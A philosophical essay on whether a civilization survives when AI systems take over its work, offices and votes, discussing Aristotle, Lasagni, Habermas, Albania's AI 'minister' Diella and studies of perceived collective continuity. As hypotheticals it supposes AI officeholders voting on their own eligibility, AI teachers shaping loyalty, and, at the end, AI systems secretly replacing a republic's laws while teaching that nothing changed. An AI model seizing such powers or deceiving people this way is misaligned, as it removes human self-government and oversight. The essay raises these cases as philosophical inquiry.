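A civilization includes institutions and traditions, so a living population may be too little to count as one. Suppose a republic of a million people abolishes every post, and machines feed its people in separate homes that they never leave. The simple view that a society is its people implies that nothing has ended. But Aristotle remarked that the same performers can make up a tragic chorus and then a comic one, which suggests that something has ended here even though the people remain.

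One reply is that the society continues and merely stops being a civilization. This works if being a civilization is a phase that a group of people can pass through, like being a teenager. A teenager who turns twenty doesn't cease to exist. But a civilization may be more like a clay statue. If someone squashes the statue, most people would say that it is gone, even though the clay remains. In the same way, a civilization could cease to exist while its people remain. Hawley prefers to treat a statue and its clay as one object, which fits the reply. She adds that other theories of parts and wholes also work for groups, so someone could accept that societies consist of people and still hold that the civilization ended.

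A defender could instead give up the simple version and require that the people share a life, with a common language, marriages, friendships and children to bring up. The people at Stage 3 pass this test, while the people in separate homes fail it. Peoples who kept a common life for centuries after losing their state lend this version some support. I think this is the better reply, but once ties between members matter, a defender must explain why raising children together counts and running the courts together does not.

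The best reason I can see for this view is that raising children is how a society gets its next members. A society can still raise children after its courts close, but if it stops having them it will end, however well its courts are run. But schools also do some of the work of raising children, and at Stage 3 the teachers are AI systems. If AI teachers did nearly all of that work, the parents' share might become too small to support the view.

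### Newborns, immigrants and AI systems

In 150 years none of the original million will be alive, with or without AI. The member view therefore has to count newcomers as members, but it doesn't by itself determine which ones. Effingham's later pairs could contain the names of AI systems as easily as those of children. If AI systems could join as children do, the republic in the reverse case would still have members, so it would persist on the member view as well as the role view.

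The simplest way to exclude AI systems is to define membership by *descent*. A newborn belongs because her parents do, and an AI system has no parents. But this also excludes immigrants and, strictly speaking, children adopted from abroad. We could let upbringing count as well as birth, but then AI becomes harder to exclude. If the republic's engineers built its AI systems and trained them on what its people had written, someone might say that the society had brought them up. A defender of descent can insist on biological parentage, but adopted children show that it isn't necessary.

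Another possibility is consent. Locke bases society on an agreement, and an infant can't agree to anything, so on a strict reading children would stay outside until they were old enough to join. Hume's account, in which newcomers adapt to the constitution they find, is a more realistic description of how most people come to belong. Consent might even favour AI, since a system could promise on its first day of operation to obey the laws. That would be real consent only if the system understood the promise and could refuse to make it. Locke's agreement is also one that each person has with the rest, so the existing members would have to agree too.

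Under *admission*, a society's own rules determine who joins. Hawley gives the example of the Institute of Philosophy in London, which admits both individual philosophers and whole university departments. We have to check the Institute's website to learn that belonging to a member department doesn't make a professor a member. Epstein adds that for many groups it is essential that members enter by a particular route, such as election, initiation or appointment. The republic could admit its members' children at birth and everyone else by naturalization. AI systems would then be members only if the people let them in.

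Giving an AI system a post would not by itself make it a member of the republic. Hawley points out that a gym's members don't make up the gym, because they are customers with contracts. An AI surgeon could likewise be a supplier to the republic. It could also be part of the republic without being a member, like a judge's arm or a university's library.

If a society can admit new members, the outcome in the reverse case depends on whether the people naturalized the AI systems while they were alive. If they did so at Stage 2, the republic still has members after the last human dies, so it persists even on the member view. If they never did, it ends. A naturalization law passed at Stage 3 would be harder to assess, because the AI systems cast the votes by then and would be deciding on their own membership.

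There must also be some limit on what a society can admit as a member. Making its bridges citizens would not keep the republic in existence after its people were gone. Strohmaier (2019), in *Group Membership and Parthood*, treats members as agents that are part of a group and have been given the task of contributing to it. This definition excludes bridges without mentioning humans, but it suits a committee better than a society, because a newborn has no task and is hardly an agent yet. An AI judge may meet both conditions. At Stage 3, the definition could therefore include the AI systems and exclude many of the people, unless family life counts as a contribution.

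A defender of the member view needs a condition for membership that newborns and immigrants meet but bridges don't. One candidate is having a life that can go well or badly for the one who lives it. Foreigners and animals also meet this condition, so it could determine only who is eligible to become a member. It would exclude AI systems permanently only if they can't have such a life, and philosophers disagree about whether they can.

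## Views that tie membership to roles

One old view is that the members of a society are the people who do something in it that outsiders don't. In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle gave the classic version in *Politics* when he asked who counts as a citizen of a Greek city.

### Aristotle's citizen

Aristotle defined a citizen as someone who shares in judging and in holding office. He argued that living in a city isn't enough, because slaves and resident foreigners live there too. The right to sue and be sued isn't enough either, since a treaty can give it to foreigners. In practice people went by descent, but descent can't explain how a city's founders came to be citizens.

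Aristotle counted jurors and assembly members as officeholders because he thought it ridiculous to say that people with so much power do not govern. His definition of a citizen as someone who holds office suited democracies best. In Sparta and Carthage, particular magistrates decided lawsuits, so he widened the definition to cover anyone with the power to take part in a state's deliberations or courts.

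Aristotle also asked when a city is the same city. Some people of his time refused to honour contracts after a tyranny fell, arguing that the tyrant, not the city, had made them. Aristotle thought it superficial to look only at the place and its inhabitants. He defined a city as a partnership of citizens in a constitution, by which he meant the arrangement of its offices, especially the highest. When the constitution changes, the partnership changes too, just as the same singers form one chorus for a tragedy and another for a comedy. He concluded that a city remains the same chiefly by keeping the same constitution, "whether the inhabitants are the same or entirely different".

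At Stage 2 of the invented republic, humans still rule and vote, so the voters remain citizens by Aristotle's definition. He would hardly have minded that they no longer work, because he thought labourers had no chance to practise virtue and that the best city would deny them citizenship. He mentions a law at Thebes that barred people from office until they had been out of business for ten years, a requirement the republic's former workers would eventually meet.

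At Stage 3 the humans have no vote, no office and no seat on a jury, so by Aristotle's definition they are residents of the republic and no longer its citizens. He wrote that someone excluded from a state's honours is no better than an alien. The AI systems would meet his definition. When Cleisthenes enrolled foreigners and slaves as citizens of Athens, people doubted that they should be citizens, and Aristotle replied that whoever holds such an office is a citizen, even if he holds it unjustly. He assumed that officeholders were human, but the wording of his definition doesn't require it.

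Whether the city at Stage 3 is a different one depends on what Aristotle meant by a constitution. If a constitution is only a list of offices and their powers, the republic has the same one throughout, and Aristotle would agree with the role view even in the reverse case. But he also distinguished constitutions by who holds supreme power, which is the people in a democracy and the few in an oligarchy. By that standard, a handful of rich families who took every seat in a democratic assembly would change the constitution without abolishing any seats. This second reading fits better, because Aristotle says that the constitution is in fact the government, and his main example of a change is a city passing from oligarchy or tyranny to democracy. Supreme power passes from the people to AI at Stage 3, so on this reading a different city replaces the old one.

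Aristotle's comparison with a chorus understates the change, because singers who move from tragedy to comedy still perform, whereas the humans at Stage 3 no longer perform the civilization's roles. His account of household rule fits them better. He distinguished rule among equals, who take turns in office, from the rule of a household, which the head exercises mainly for the good of those under him. The humans at Stage 3 live well but never take a turn in office, so on his account they live in something like a very large household.

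None of this settles what the republic owes. Aristotle called it "quite another question" whether a state must keep its engagements when its form of government changes. So a bank that holds the republic's bonds may have a good claim at Stage 3 even if the city that issued them no longer exists. For the same reason, the treasury's continued payments are weak evidence that the city is the same.

### People who hold no office

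Young children and retired jurors have no office and no vote, but they plainly belong to the city. Aristotle called them citizens in a qualified sense, since the children are not yet of age and the old men are past the age of service.

This reply applies to the republic only for a while. On the first day of Stage 3, every adult who used to vote is in the old man's position. The children are in a worse position. Aristotle says that children are citizens only on an assumption, presumably that they will grow up to take their share, and at Stage 3 no child will. After a century or so, when the former voters have died, nobody in the republic would be a citizen even in the qualified sense.

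The reply does not cover people who could never expect a share. Athens excluded women from its assembly and courts for life, yet they were clearly part of Athenian civilization. Aristotle did not claim otherwise, because he was defining only citizens. He held that a city also needs many people, such as labourers and slaves, whom it does not count as citizens. Humans at Stage 3 do not rule the republic, and AI does the work that made those non-citizens necessary, so Aristotle had no name for a whole population in their position.

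A defender of the participation view can answer that having a family role or being cared for also counts as taking part. Parsons described a role for the sick, in which other people excuse them from their normal duties and expect them in return to try to get well. A baby has no duties, but its parents, aunts and grandparents have duties to one another because of it, and as one of the next generation of members it is learning the society's language and manners. On this wider version of the view, children, invalids and Athenian women all take part in their society.

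But the million humans at Stage 3 also have such roles, since they are still parents, patients and grandchildren. Like the member view, the wider version therefore counts everybody as still belonging, and it no longer explains why anyone would see a break at Stage 3. If the defender counts only work and government again, the break returns, but so does the verdict on the women of Athens. The narrower version would also exclude a severely disabled adult who has never held a job and never will, which few people would accept.

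A position between the two versions may be possible. Receiving care connects a patient to whoever gives it. When a human nurse looks after a retired judge, two members of the republic deal with each other. If an AI nurse does it, the judge is still a patient, but that role no longer connects her to another human. At Stage 3 the nurses, doctors and teachers are all AI systems, so people would take part in the society of other people mainly through family and friendship. That is less than before, although many people would call it the most important part. The wider version is more plausible as an account of who belongs, while Aristotle's narrower definition better describes who governs.

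### Four ways for a society to end

In 1950 David Aberle, Marion Levy and other American social scientists defined a society by what its people do together, without requiring each of them to hold an office. They described a society as a group that shares a self-sufficient system of action, can outlast the life of an individual, and recruits its members at least partly by sexual reproduction. A system of action is the whole pattern of what people do and expect of one another when they farm, trade, settle quarrels and bring up children. It is self-sufficient if it meets the group's needs without relying on another society.

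They also listed four conditions that would end a society. The table applies them to the republic.

| Ending | What happens | In the republic |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction or dispersal** | Most members die or scatter | Happens in the reverse case, not at Stage 3 |
| **Apathy** | Members lose the motivation to act | Possible at Stage 3, depending on how people live |
| **War of all against all** | Groups exploit or destroy one another by force | Does not happen, because the AI courts still enforce the laws |
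| **Absorption** | The group becomes part of another society | Possible at Stage 3 only if the AI systems belong to another society |

Apathy and absorption matter most here, because a society can end in either way while its members are alive and healthy.

Apathy normally ends a society by stopping the work. Suppose nine people in ten lose all interest in anything outside their own bedrooms. In a republic without AI, most farms and hospitals would soon close. At Stage 1, where AI does 90% of the work, the remaining tenth could just about do the work left for humans. At Stage 3, no harvest would fail as a result. AI thus prevents the usual damage from apathy, but apathy could still end the society under the 1950 definition, which requires a group that shares a system of action. People who do nothing together share no such system, even if services keep running.

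The description of Stage 3 doesn't imply that people are apathetic, however. A woman who coaches a football team and quarrels with her brother about their mother's house is motivated, even if she takes no interest in the AI courts. Indifference to public affairs isn't enough to end a society, since many countries with low election turnout are not close to ending. Apathy that could end the republic would have to affect families and friendships too, and having no post doesn't make that inevitable.

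Whether the humans have been absorbed depends on what the AI systems are. If they are equipment, like tractors, the humans still have a self-sufficient system of action and have not been absorbed. If they are members, the republic has admitted newcomers who were not born into it, which the definition allows because it requires only some members to come from sexual reproduction. The case is harder if the AI systems are agents but outsiders. The humans then depend on others for food, law and defence, so their own system of action is no longer self-sufficient. They would resemble a small people within a larger country who keep their own language and weddings while others run everything else.

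Even then, AI could not absorb the republic under this definition, because only another society can absorb a group, and AI systems that don't reproduce sexually are not a society. Someone could avoid this result by dropping the reproduction requirement. But that would also remove the reason for denying that a society exists in the reverse case, where no humans are left to have children. The AI systems that go on planting wheat after the last human dies might then be a society, and perhaps the same one as before.

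### Rules about who may hold a role

The 1950 definition puts a requirement on the group as a whole. A society might instead set occupancy conditions, which are requirements on who may fill each role. Lasagni uses these conditions to improve Ritchie's account of groups as networks of positions filled by people. Ritchie allows a position to restrict who may fill it, even to one particular person.

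Lasagni's example is the band Florence and the Machine. Florence Welch has been its singer since 2007. The drummer, Christopher Hayden, left in 2018, and fans still treat it as the same band, but many of them would say the band was over if Welch left. This seems to be a problem for a theory that says a band survives as long as its structure does, because a new singer could take Welch's place. Lasagni replies that the structure may itself require Welch as the singer but allow any drummer.

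This is true of the band because of what Lasagni calls the *grounds* of a structure, the agreements, laws, habits and beliefs on which it depends. The band's grounds might include the members' agreement, the recording contract and perhaps what its fans expect. If the members had agreed only that there would be a singer, the band could survive without Welch.

Grounds also limit how far a structure can change. Suppose a committee of five awards a prize by majority vote, then decides that all five must agree. According to Lasagni, the committee survives the change if its charter permits both methods or leaves the choice to the members. If the charter forbids unanimous voting and gives the members no power to amend it, the committee that votes by the new method is a different committee. The committee also survives a change that the charter does not mention, such as electing a spokesperson, unless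 another ground rules out the change, such as an outside authority with the sole power to make appointments.

It is hard to accept that the forbidden change ends the committee. Lasagni adds that such a change would probably bring sanctions, but if the old committee no longer exists, the organizers can sanction only a new committee that never had the charter. It is more natural to say that the same committee has broken its rules and that its award is void. A group's charter would then determine which changes are valid, and a group that made an invalid change would still exist but would have broken its rules.

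A constitution can serve as the charter. Lasagni does not discuss AI, so the following table extends the account to the republic's ruling posts and adds the milder verdict just suggested.

| What the constitution requires | How AI comes to hold the posts | Lasagni's account | The milder verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful appointment only** | By lawful appointment | Same republic | Same republic |
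| **Human holders, but voters may amend this** | Human voters amend it first | Same republic | Same republic |
| **Human holders** | Without any amendment | A different republic | Same republic, with its ruling posts legally vacant |
| **Nothing either way** | By ordinary appointment | Depends on other grounds, such as custom | Depends on other grounds, such as custom |

The second row has a real parallel in Italy, which reduced its parliament from 945 members to 600 in 2020 after a referendum. Lasagni says the parliament survived because the constitution permitted the change, and the law that made the change also amended the relevant articles. In the republic, the order of events matters. Human voters could open the ruling posts to AI at Stage 2, but if AI systems took the posts first and then voted to make themselves eligible, they would be using a power that the old rule denied them.

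The fourth row is probably the most realistic. People who wrote constitutions before AI existed had no reason to exclude it, so whether an AI may serve as a judge depends on unwritten grounds. Lasagni admits that these are hard to identify and can change slowly without anyone deciding to change them. People who have watched software draft opinions for forty years may stop expecting a judge to be human, and an AI appointment that would once have broken the court's unwritten rules might then be unremarkable. On this account, the same final arrangement could end a court if it arrived overnight but leave it intact if it arrived gradually. This may be right about institutions that rest on what people expect, even though it sounds arbitrary, because a slow change gives people time to revise their expectations.

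### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's president, Bajram Begaj, signed decrees for a new cabinet under Prime Minister Edi Rama. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that they covered 16 ministries and an AI "minister" named Diella, assigned to oversee public procurement. Critics called the appointment unconstitutional because Diella is not human and has no Albanian citizenship, according to Dnews' *Αλβανία*. In their view, only a human with Albanian citizenship can hold a minister's post.

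Although Diella is called a virtual minister, the decrees make the prime minister responsible for setting it up and running it, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*. Rama cited this responsibility when he yielded part of his speaking time for Diella's speech in parliament (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. On 8 October 2026, a majority of the court rejected the request on grounds of jurisdiction, without deciding whether an AI system could be a minister (Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). The disputed passages concerned only the prime minister and set no general rule that the court could review. The lawmakers also had no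 standing to bring a dispute over the powers of other state bodies. And regardless of what the decrees called Diella, the court found no constitutional officeholder whose eligibility it could examine.

The court's reasons, published on 9 November, do describe Diella's legal status. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as calling the virtual minister an AI program that is not a natural person and has no legal capacity. The constitutional rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. It is also not a ministry, because it has no organization, property or legal responsibility of its own. The court regarded it as a tool for processing data in public tenders.

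The critics and the court drew opposite conclusions from the fact that Diella is not a person. The critics said that it therefore fails the test for ministers, while the court said that the test does not apply to it. Labelling an object "minister" does not appoint it to anything, so a rule that ministers must be citizens does not disqualify it. The court's approach reserves the post of minister for humans, as the critics wanted, but leaves Diella's label in place.

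The court was firmer about who is responsible for what Diella does. According to the announcement reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Radio Nacional reports that the body or official to whom the law gives the power remains responsible for anything an institution does through AI. An official with the power to award a public contract would therefore have to authorize it and, in practice, sign it. The court also said that institutions must keep the system under human oversight and be able to suspend it if someone tampers with the data.

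Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case on its merits, because a minister's function requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions (*Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*). They also refused to treat the title as only a matter of image. The majority and the dissenters agreed that Diella cannot exercise a minister's powers, but disagreed over whether a government may call it a minister.

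Albania therefore corresponds to Stage 1 of the invented republic, where humans hold the posts and software does some of the work. The case shows that naming software in a decree is not enough to transfer a post. For a republic to reach Stage 3, its law would have to give AI systems their own powers and duties, and the legal capacity to hold them. The Albanian court said that adopting a tool cannot do this, but it did not say whether a constitutional amendment could.

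### Writing "human only" into a role

If occupancy conditions can end an institution, they seem too easy to stipulate. A philosopher can decide whether the republic ends at Stage 3 just by including or omitting "human only" in the role of judge, without learning anything about the republic.

Lasagni's grounds provide part of a reply. A role has an occupancy condition only if some actual law, agreement or custom gives it one, and philosophers can't add one, although legislatures can. Suppose that parliament passes a law reserving the baking of bread to humans. A bakery run by machines would break the law, but it would still be a bakery that sells bread. The law restricts who may do the job without changing what the job is. Similarly, if Americans lowered the minimum age for their president from 35 to 30, they would not be replacing the presidency with a new office.

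We therefore need a way to tell a rule of eligibility from a requirement of the role itself. One test is to ask what the role would lose if its holder didn't meet the condition. A 34-year-old president could do everything the office requires, so the age limit is a rule of eligibility. A bridge inspector needs to find cracks, and if an AI system finds them more reliably, the requirement that the inspector be human also looks like a rule of eligibility, which a society could drop without losing the role.

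The Albanian dissenters had a better reason, which is that ministers have to answer for what they decide. Parliament can question and dismiss them, and courts can punish them if they take bribes. A minister that could not bear responsibility would fail to perform part of the role, even if all its decisions were excellent. But this reason supports requiring that ministers be able to bear responsibility, whether or not they are human. It would exclude AI systems only for as long as they can't be responsible for anything.

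Voting is different because the citizens of a self-governing republic choose the people who make the laws they live under. At Stage 3, AI systems fill in the ballots, so a government is still chosen, but the people no longer choose it. More capable AI would not restore their choice, because the problem is who votes, regardless of how well they do it. If the republic had made the AI systems citizens, those systems would be governing themselves, but the million humans would still be living under laws in which they had no say. The condition that matters here is that the people who live under the laws are among those who vote.

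The same argument applies less directly to the legislature and to juries, because citizens can govern themselves through representatives. It has little force for surgeons and farm managers. So the occupancy conditions that pass the test apply mostly to the vote and the ruling posts, and hardly at all to the producing posts. Anyone who relies on these conditions should expect a break at Stage 3 rather than Stage 2, as Aristotle's definition also implies.

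If nobody else may vote on the people's behalf, self-government ends at Stage 3, but it is less clear that the society ends too. That conclusion requires Aristotle's premise that a city is its constitution, which Locke would reject because he thought a society could outlive its government. The argument also gives an odd result for countries that never governed themselves. The subjects of an absolute monarch have no vote to lose, so if AI replaced the king, only one post would change hands, and the subjects would have the same say in their laws as before.

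## The view that members' self-recognition decides

According to the recognition view, a society lasts as long as its members see themselves in its tradition. The subjects of an absolute monarch, for example, have no say in their laws, but they can still think of the kingdom as theirs, with its saints' days, old wars and burial customs. Fine counted the shared thought that this is *our* nation among the things that hold a group together. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who criticized Luhmann's systems theory, examined whether we can use such a thought to determine when a society has ended.

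### Renewal or replacement

In *Legitimation Crisis* (German 1973, English 1975), Habermas asked what it means for a society to be in crisis, starting from the example of illness. A doctor can measure how far an infection has pushed a body from its healthy state, and the patient's feelings are at most a symptom. But Habermas argued that nobody would call the turning point of an illness a crisis if there were no patient living through it.

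Systems theorists defined a social crisis without considering how the society's members experience it. They held that a society is in crisis when its structure allows fewer ways of solving problems than it needs in order to continue. Habermas replied that they had no clear way to say what it means for a society to continue. An organism has definite boundaries, and its temperature and blood pressure can vary only within limits that a doctor can measure. A society can change its parts, its goals or both, and carry on in a new form. One observer can describe the change as learning and another as collapse, and systems theorists can't show which of them is right. Radcliffe-Brown had noticed the same difference, but he thought it only limited a useful comparison between societies and organisms.

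Suppose that over twenty years the republic replaces its human officeholders with AI systems and pursues comfort instead of full employment. An analyst with complete figures on harvests, taxes and court delays could not tell from them whether the republic had adapted well or had ended and been replaced by something more efficient.

Historians do, however, distinguish the fall of an empire from a reform. Habermas thought they do this by looking at how members identify one another as belonging to the same group. They treat a break in tradition as a sign of collapse. On this approach, a society has lost its identity once "later generations no longer recognize themselves within the once-constitutive tradition", meaning the tradition that made it the society it was. A retired judge at Stage 3 may feel at home in the republic, but the test also applies to her great-grandchildren, who will never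 have known a human judge.

### System and life-world

Habermas wanted to keep part of systems theory, and he proposed looking at every society from two perspectives. Seen as a *system*, a society steers itself, meaning it keeps going in a changing environment by raising taxes, producing food and keeping order. Seen as a *life-world*, it is a shared world of meanings and norms in which people talk and deal with one another.

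As part of a system, a prison sentence closes a case and may deter other offenders. As part of a life-world, it also carries a claim to be right, which the offender, the victim and the neighbours can accept or dispute. Habermas called such a claim a *validity claim*, because whoever makes it can be asked for reasons. He thought that people who see only the life-world overlook what it takes to keep a society running, and that those who see only the system overlook the fact that people recognize norms as binding, even norms they often break.

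At Stage 3 the system could work well while the life-world faded. The AI officeholders balance the budget and clear the court backlog. People comply with court sentences because there is no point in arguing, and the anniversary of the republic's founding means nothing to them except that deliveries come late. The role view and the member view both imply that this republic persists, but the recognition view implies that it has ended.

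In the societies Habermas studied, a change like this would soon have caused trouble for the state. He argued that a modern state needs its citizens' loyalty, that its economy needs people willing to study and work, and that both the loyalty and the willingness depend on traditions officials can't create at will. AI officeholders at Stage 3 need neither from the humans, so the republic could lose its people's recognition without any service getting worse.

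Habermas took a similar possibility seriously, because Luhmann believed that complex societies no longer hold together through shared norms. Habermas admitted that he could not see how to settle this directly by evidence. He suggested that the question might be the practical one of whether people should want a society's identity to form through the minds of its members. He thought they should, and ended the book by defending the struggle against a system stabilized "over the heads of its citizens". This is a reason to want a society that its members recognize, but someone could share that wish and still think that a society without their recognition would be the same society in a worse condition.

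### Members who misjudge their own society

Habermas himself raised two difficulties for the historians' test. First, a break in tradition is an inexact sign, because the ways people hand down a tradition also change. If grandparents once taught the republic's history through songs, schools later taught it from books and AI systems now teach it in conversation, it is hard to say whether the tradition has broken or is only being passed on in a new way. Second, members can be wrong about their situation. People have often believed they were living through a crisis when they were not, and if their beliefs were the only evidence, nobody could tell a real crisis from an imagined one.

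His answer was that real crises come from unsolved steering problems, which exist whether or not people understand them. At Stage 1 of the republic, AI leaves the people who hold posts far too little work. If pay depends on hours worked, most of them can no longer live on their wages. They may mistakenly blame foreigners or laziness. But a family that can't pay its rent stops believing that honest work earns a living, and that belief was one of the norms holding the republic together. The steering problem affects people's beliefs indirectly, by damaging a norm they share.

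Habermas thought that a steering problem threatens a society's identity only when the society can't solve it within its *principle of organization*. This principle is a very general rule that limits how much the society can learn without losing its identity.

| Kind of society | Principle of organization | How crises typically arise |
|---|---|---|
| **"Primitive", in his terminology** | Kinship, with roles set by age and sex | Outside pressures such as war, trade or population growth overload it |
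| **Traditional** | Class rule through a state | Heavier repression costs the rulers their legitimacy |
| **Liberal-capitalist** | Wage labour and capital | Economic failure turns directly into social conflict |

If the republic is a liberal-capitalist society, it could solve its problem at Stage 1 by shortening the working week and raising hourly pay, since people would still live by selling their labour. At Stage 2 hardly anyone would, because AI holds all the producing posts. The republic would then have outgrown its principle of organization, even if humans still governed it and all of them thought of it as theirs. So the principle meant to correct people's mistaken impressions could override their recognition completely.

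This is too strict as a test of persistence. England changed from a traditional society, in Habermas's sense, to a capitalist one, yet few people would say that England ended and another country began. His principles distinguish kinds of society, and a country can change from one kind to another. Habermas described his examples as loose remarks and said that he had no theory of social evolution to support them.

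Habermas's answer also doesn't explain how a society could lose its identity without a crisis, although it does explain how people can think that their society is in crisis when it isn't. This omission is important at Stage 3. If the AI systems govern well, there are no unsolved steering problems, and so no crisis as he understood it, yet three generations could lose interest in the republic's tradition while everything around them worked.

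### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists have asked people whether they see their group as continuous. In 2007 Fabio Sani and his colleagues introduced a twelve-item questionnaire for this purpose in *Perceived collective continuity*. Six items concern *cultural* continuity, the belief that the group passes its values and traditions from one generation to the next. The other six concern *historical* continuity, the belief that the events and periods of the group's past are connected and form a coherent story.

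*Perceiving collective continuity* (Sani, 2008) reports a series of studies in Scotland and Spain. The table gives the main results. The numbers in the first four rows are on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship.

| Participants | What the study examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **200 students in Dundee** | Whether belief in continuity goes with identifying with the group | It does (0.43) |
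| **180 members of the public in Dundee and Edinburgh** | The same question | It does (0.42) |
| **150 people in Dundee and 145 in Valencia** | Whether it goes with anomie, a feeling of being adrift without shared norms | It goes with less anomie (−0.27 and −0.25) |
| **80 Scottish and 90 Valencian students** | Whether it goes with wanting independence | More among Scots (0.31), less among Valencians (−0.24) |
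| **88 students in Valencia** | Whether thinking about death changes the belief | It strengthens it |

Belief in continuity is weakly correlated with anomie (r = −0.27) and accounts for about 7% of the variation in it. The correlation also doesn't show which causes which, since people who feel at home in a group may find it easier to believe that the group has lasted.

Sani attributed the results on independence to Valencians identifying more strongly with Spain than Scots did with Britain. People who feel close to the larger country can see their region's long history as one of belonging to it, while others see it as one of separation. Similarly, two people at Stage 3 could both believe firmly in the republic's continuity, yet one might welcome AI rule as the latest part of its history while the other wanted people to hold the posts again.

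Researchers elsewhere have adapted the questionnaire, with mixed results. Terskova and colleagues (2022) tested a Russian version on 637 people and found that its two-part structure fitted their answers well. *An Exploration of the Perceived Collective Continuity Scale* compared the French nation with the Camargue, a region in the south of France. The cultural and historical parts were distinct for the nation, but not for the region. In *Beliefs in national continuity are related to essentialist thinking*, belief in continuity was associated with stronger national identification across the whole sample, but not among the Indian participants. The link may therefore depend on culture.

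All these studies measure belief in continuity rather than continuity itself. Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025), following Sani, define collective continuity as a belief about the group. Such a belief can vary even when the group's history doesn't. In the experiment on death, Sani asked some students to write about their own death and others about their next important exam, and then asked all of them about Spain. Those who had written about death saw more continuity, though Spain's history was the same for both groups. A second experiment with 80 students gave the same result. A defender of the recognition view can fairly reply that recognition is a settled attitude that people share, not a score on one day. But then a survey can't by itself establish whether a society persists.

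Scores at Stage 3 would be especially hard to interpret. Elban (2022), in *The adaptation of perceived collective continuity scale*, notes that nations have a stronger sense of continuity when they feel threatened from outside. If belief in the republic's continuity rose just after AI took over the ruling posts, the rise might be a reaction to losing those posts.

People can also recognize themselves in a tradition without being proud of it. Earlier research found that people feel more anxious about their nation's future when they read that its history is discontinuous. Roth, Huber and colleagues predicted the opposite for a shameful past, because continuity then links people today to what their nation did. Habermas insisted that Germans accept that link. He argued throughout his career that postwar German democracy had to reckon with its guilt for the Nazi era, according to NPR's *Acclaimed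 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026). Recognizing a tradition as one's own can therefore involve accepting responsibility for its past as well as agreeing that it has lasted.

### Who calls the republic theirs

Suppose the humans at Stage 3 still call the republic theirs. They celebrate its founding, raise their children on its stories and argue about whether the AI courts are too harsh by the republic's standards. On the recognition view, the republic persists even though no human holds a post in it. People can keep a tradition as their own after losing the way of life it came from, as the Crow people did after the buffalo disappeared.

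The people of the republic live under its laws, which answers the objection that they resemble football fans, who say "we won" without having played. Fans don't live under the club's decisions. When the people dispute a court's sentence, they are treating the law as a norm that needs reasons, so they still share a life-world, though a poor one if the courts never take any notice. Habermas borrowed the word *inauthentic* from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni for institutions that only appear to respond to people. If an AI court thanked everyone politely for their comments and read none of them, the people might go on calling it their court because they mistook its politeness for a response to what they had said.

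Suppose that only the AI officeholders call the republic theirs. The AI judges cite its old cases and mark the anniversary of its founding, while the humans see it as just a service provider, like the water company. On the recognition view, the republic persists only if the AI systems are members and their words express recognition. If both conditions hold, the tradition has passed to the AI systems as it might pass to a new generation, and the republic would persist even if no humans were left.

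Habermas's account suggests testing whether an AI judge can question one of the republic's norms, give and accept reasons, and act differently if it loses the argument. This is a stronger test than whether it says "our republic", which a recorded museum guide can also say. An AI system might pass, but Habermas had human beings in mind. He thought that members become able to take part through upbringing, and that the way language connects people's knowledge with their motives is specifically human.

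Defenders of the view must also specify whose recognition counts and how much is enough. If 600,000 people call the republic theirs and 400,000 don't, the view doesn't determine whether it persists. Enthusiasts abroad might learn its songs and feel more attached to its history than anyone living there, but that would not keep it in existence after its own people had lost interest. To exclude these enthusiasts, a defender must first define membership, whether by descent, upbringing or admission. Recognition therefore can't be all that makes a society the same one, because it has to come from the right people.

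### Recognition that AI has shaped

At Stage 3 the teachers, editors and archivists are AI systems, so children learn what the republic is from the same kind of systems that govern it. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises concerns about AI's influence on culture in general, but here the influence extends to the belief that, on this view, decides whether the society still exists. If 95% of the people say the republic is theirs, it matters how they came to think so.

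Their recognition can still count if they learned it at school, since human teachers have always taught children to see a country as their own. Habermas thought a tradition stays alive if people pass it on without a plan, or if they knowingly interpret and criticize it, but loses its hold when officials use it as a tool. He wrote that "there is no administrative production of meaning", because attempts to manufacture loyalty fail once people see through them. Even planning a school curriculum can unsettle a tradition, by showing that the lessons could have been different.

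The republic could test this by publishing how its AI systems decide what to teach and seeing whether people still recognize themselves in it. People might stop caring about a festival if they learned that an AI ministry had designed it to keep them calm, but they might not. The French parliament made 14 July the national holiday in 1880, and people who know this still celebrate it. Habermas was probably too confident that a tradition can't survive people discovering that it was planned, especially if they grew up with it.

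The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a different test for political power. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) explains that, under this test, people's acceptance of a justification for power should not be a product of that same coercive power. Williams pointed out that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise" (quoted in *The Basic Legitimation Demand*, 2013). Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes his remedy as asking whether people not subject to force would still accept their rulers.

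Gentle AI teachers may not use force. Aytac argues that Williams's principle is really about whether people's beliefs are well founded, and that people can fail it even when nobody dominates them. The question for Stage 3 would then be whether people would still call the republic theirs if AI had not taught them to. That is very hard to answer once every child has had AI teachers. Habermas's own standard was what people would agree on in a free and informed discussion where only the better argument counted. Critics have long complained, NPR notes, that his theory of communication is idealized and ignores differences in power. This complaint is especially relevant here because AI systems would supply most of the information for the discussion.

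Even if the people fail both tests, the republic may still exist. Williams was asking when power is legitimate, which is a separate question from whether a civilization persists. If a conqueror converts people by force, their descendants may still hold the conqueror's religion sincerely, and it is theirs however it reached them. Similarly, the people of the republic could really recognize themselves in its tradition even if their rulers had no right to teach it to them.

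In a harder case, AI falsifies the tradition itself. Suppose that over sixty years the AI systems replace the republic's laws, language and holidays, and teach each new class of children that nothing has changed. Everyone feels at home, and in every survey people say that their civilization has continued unbroken. If recognition alone decides, the republic persists, but it is much more plausible that these people are mistaken about what they have inherited.

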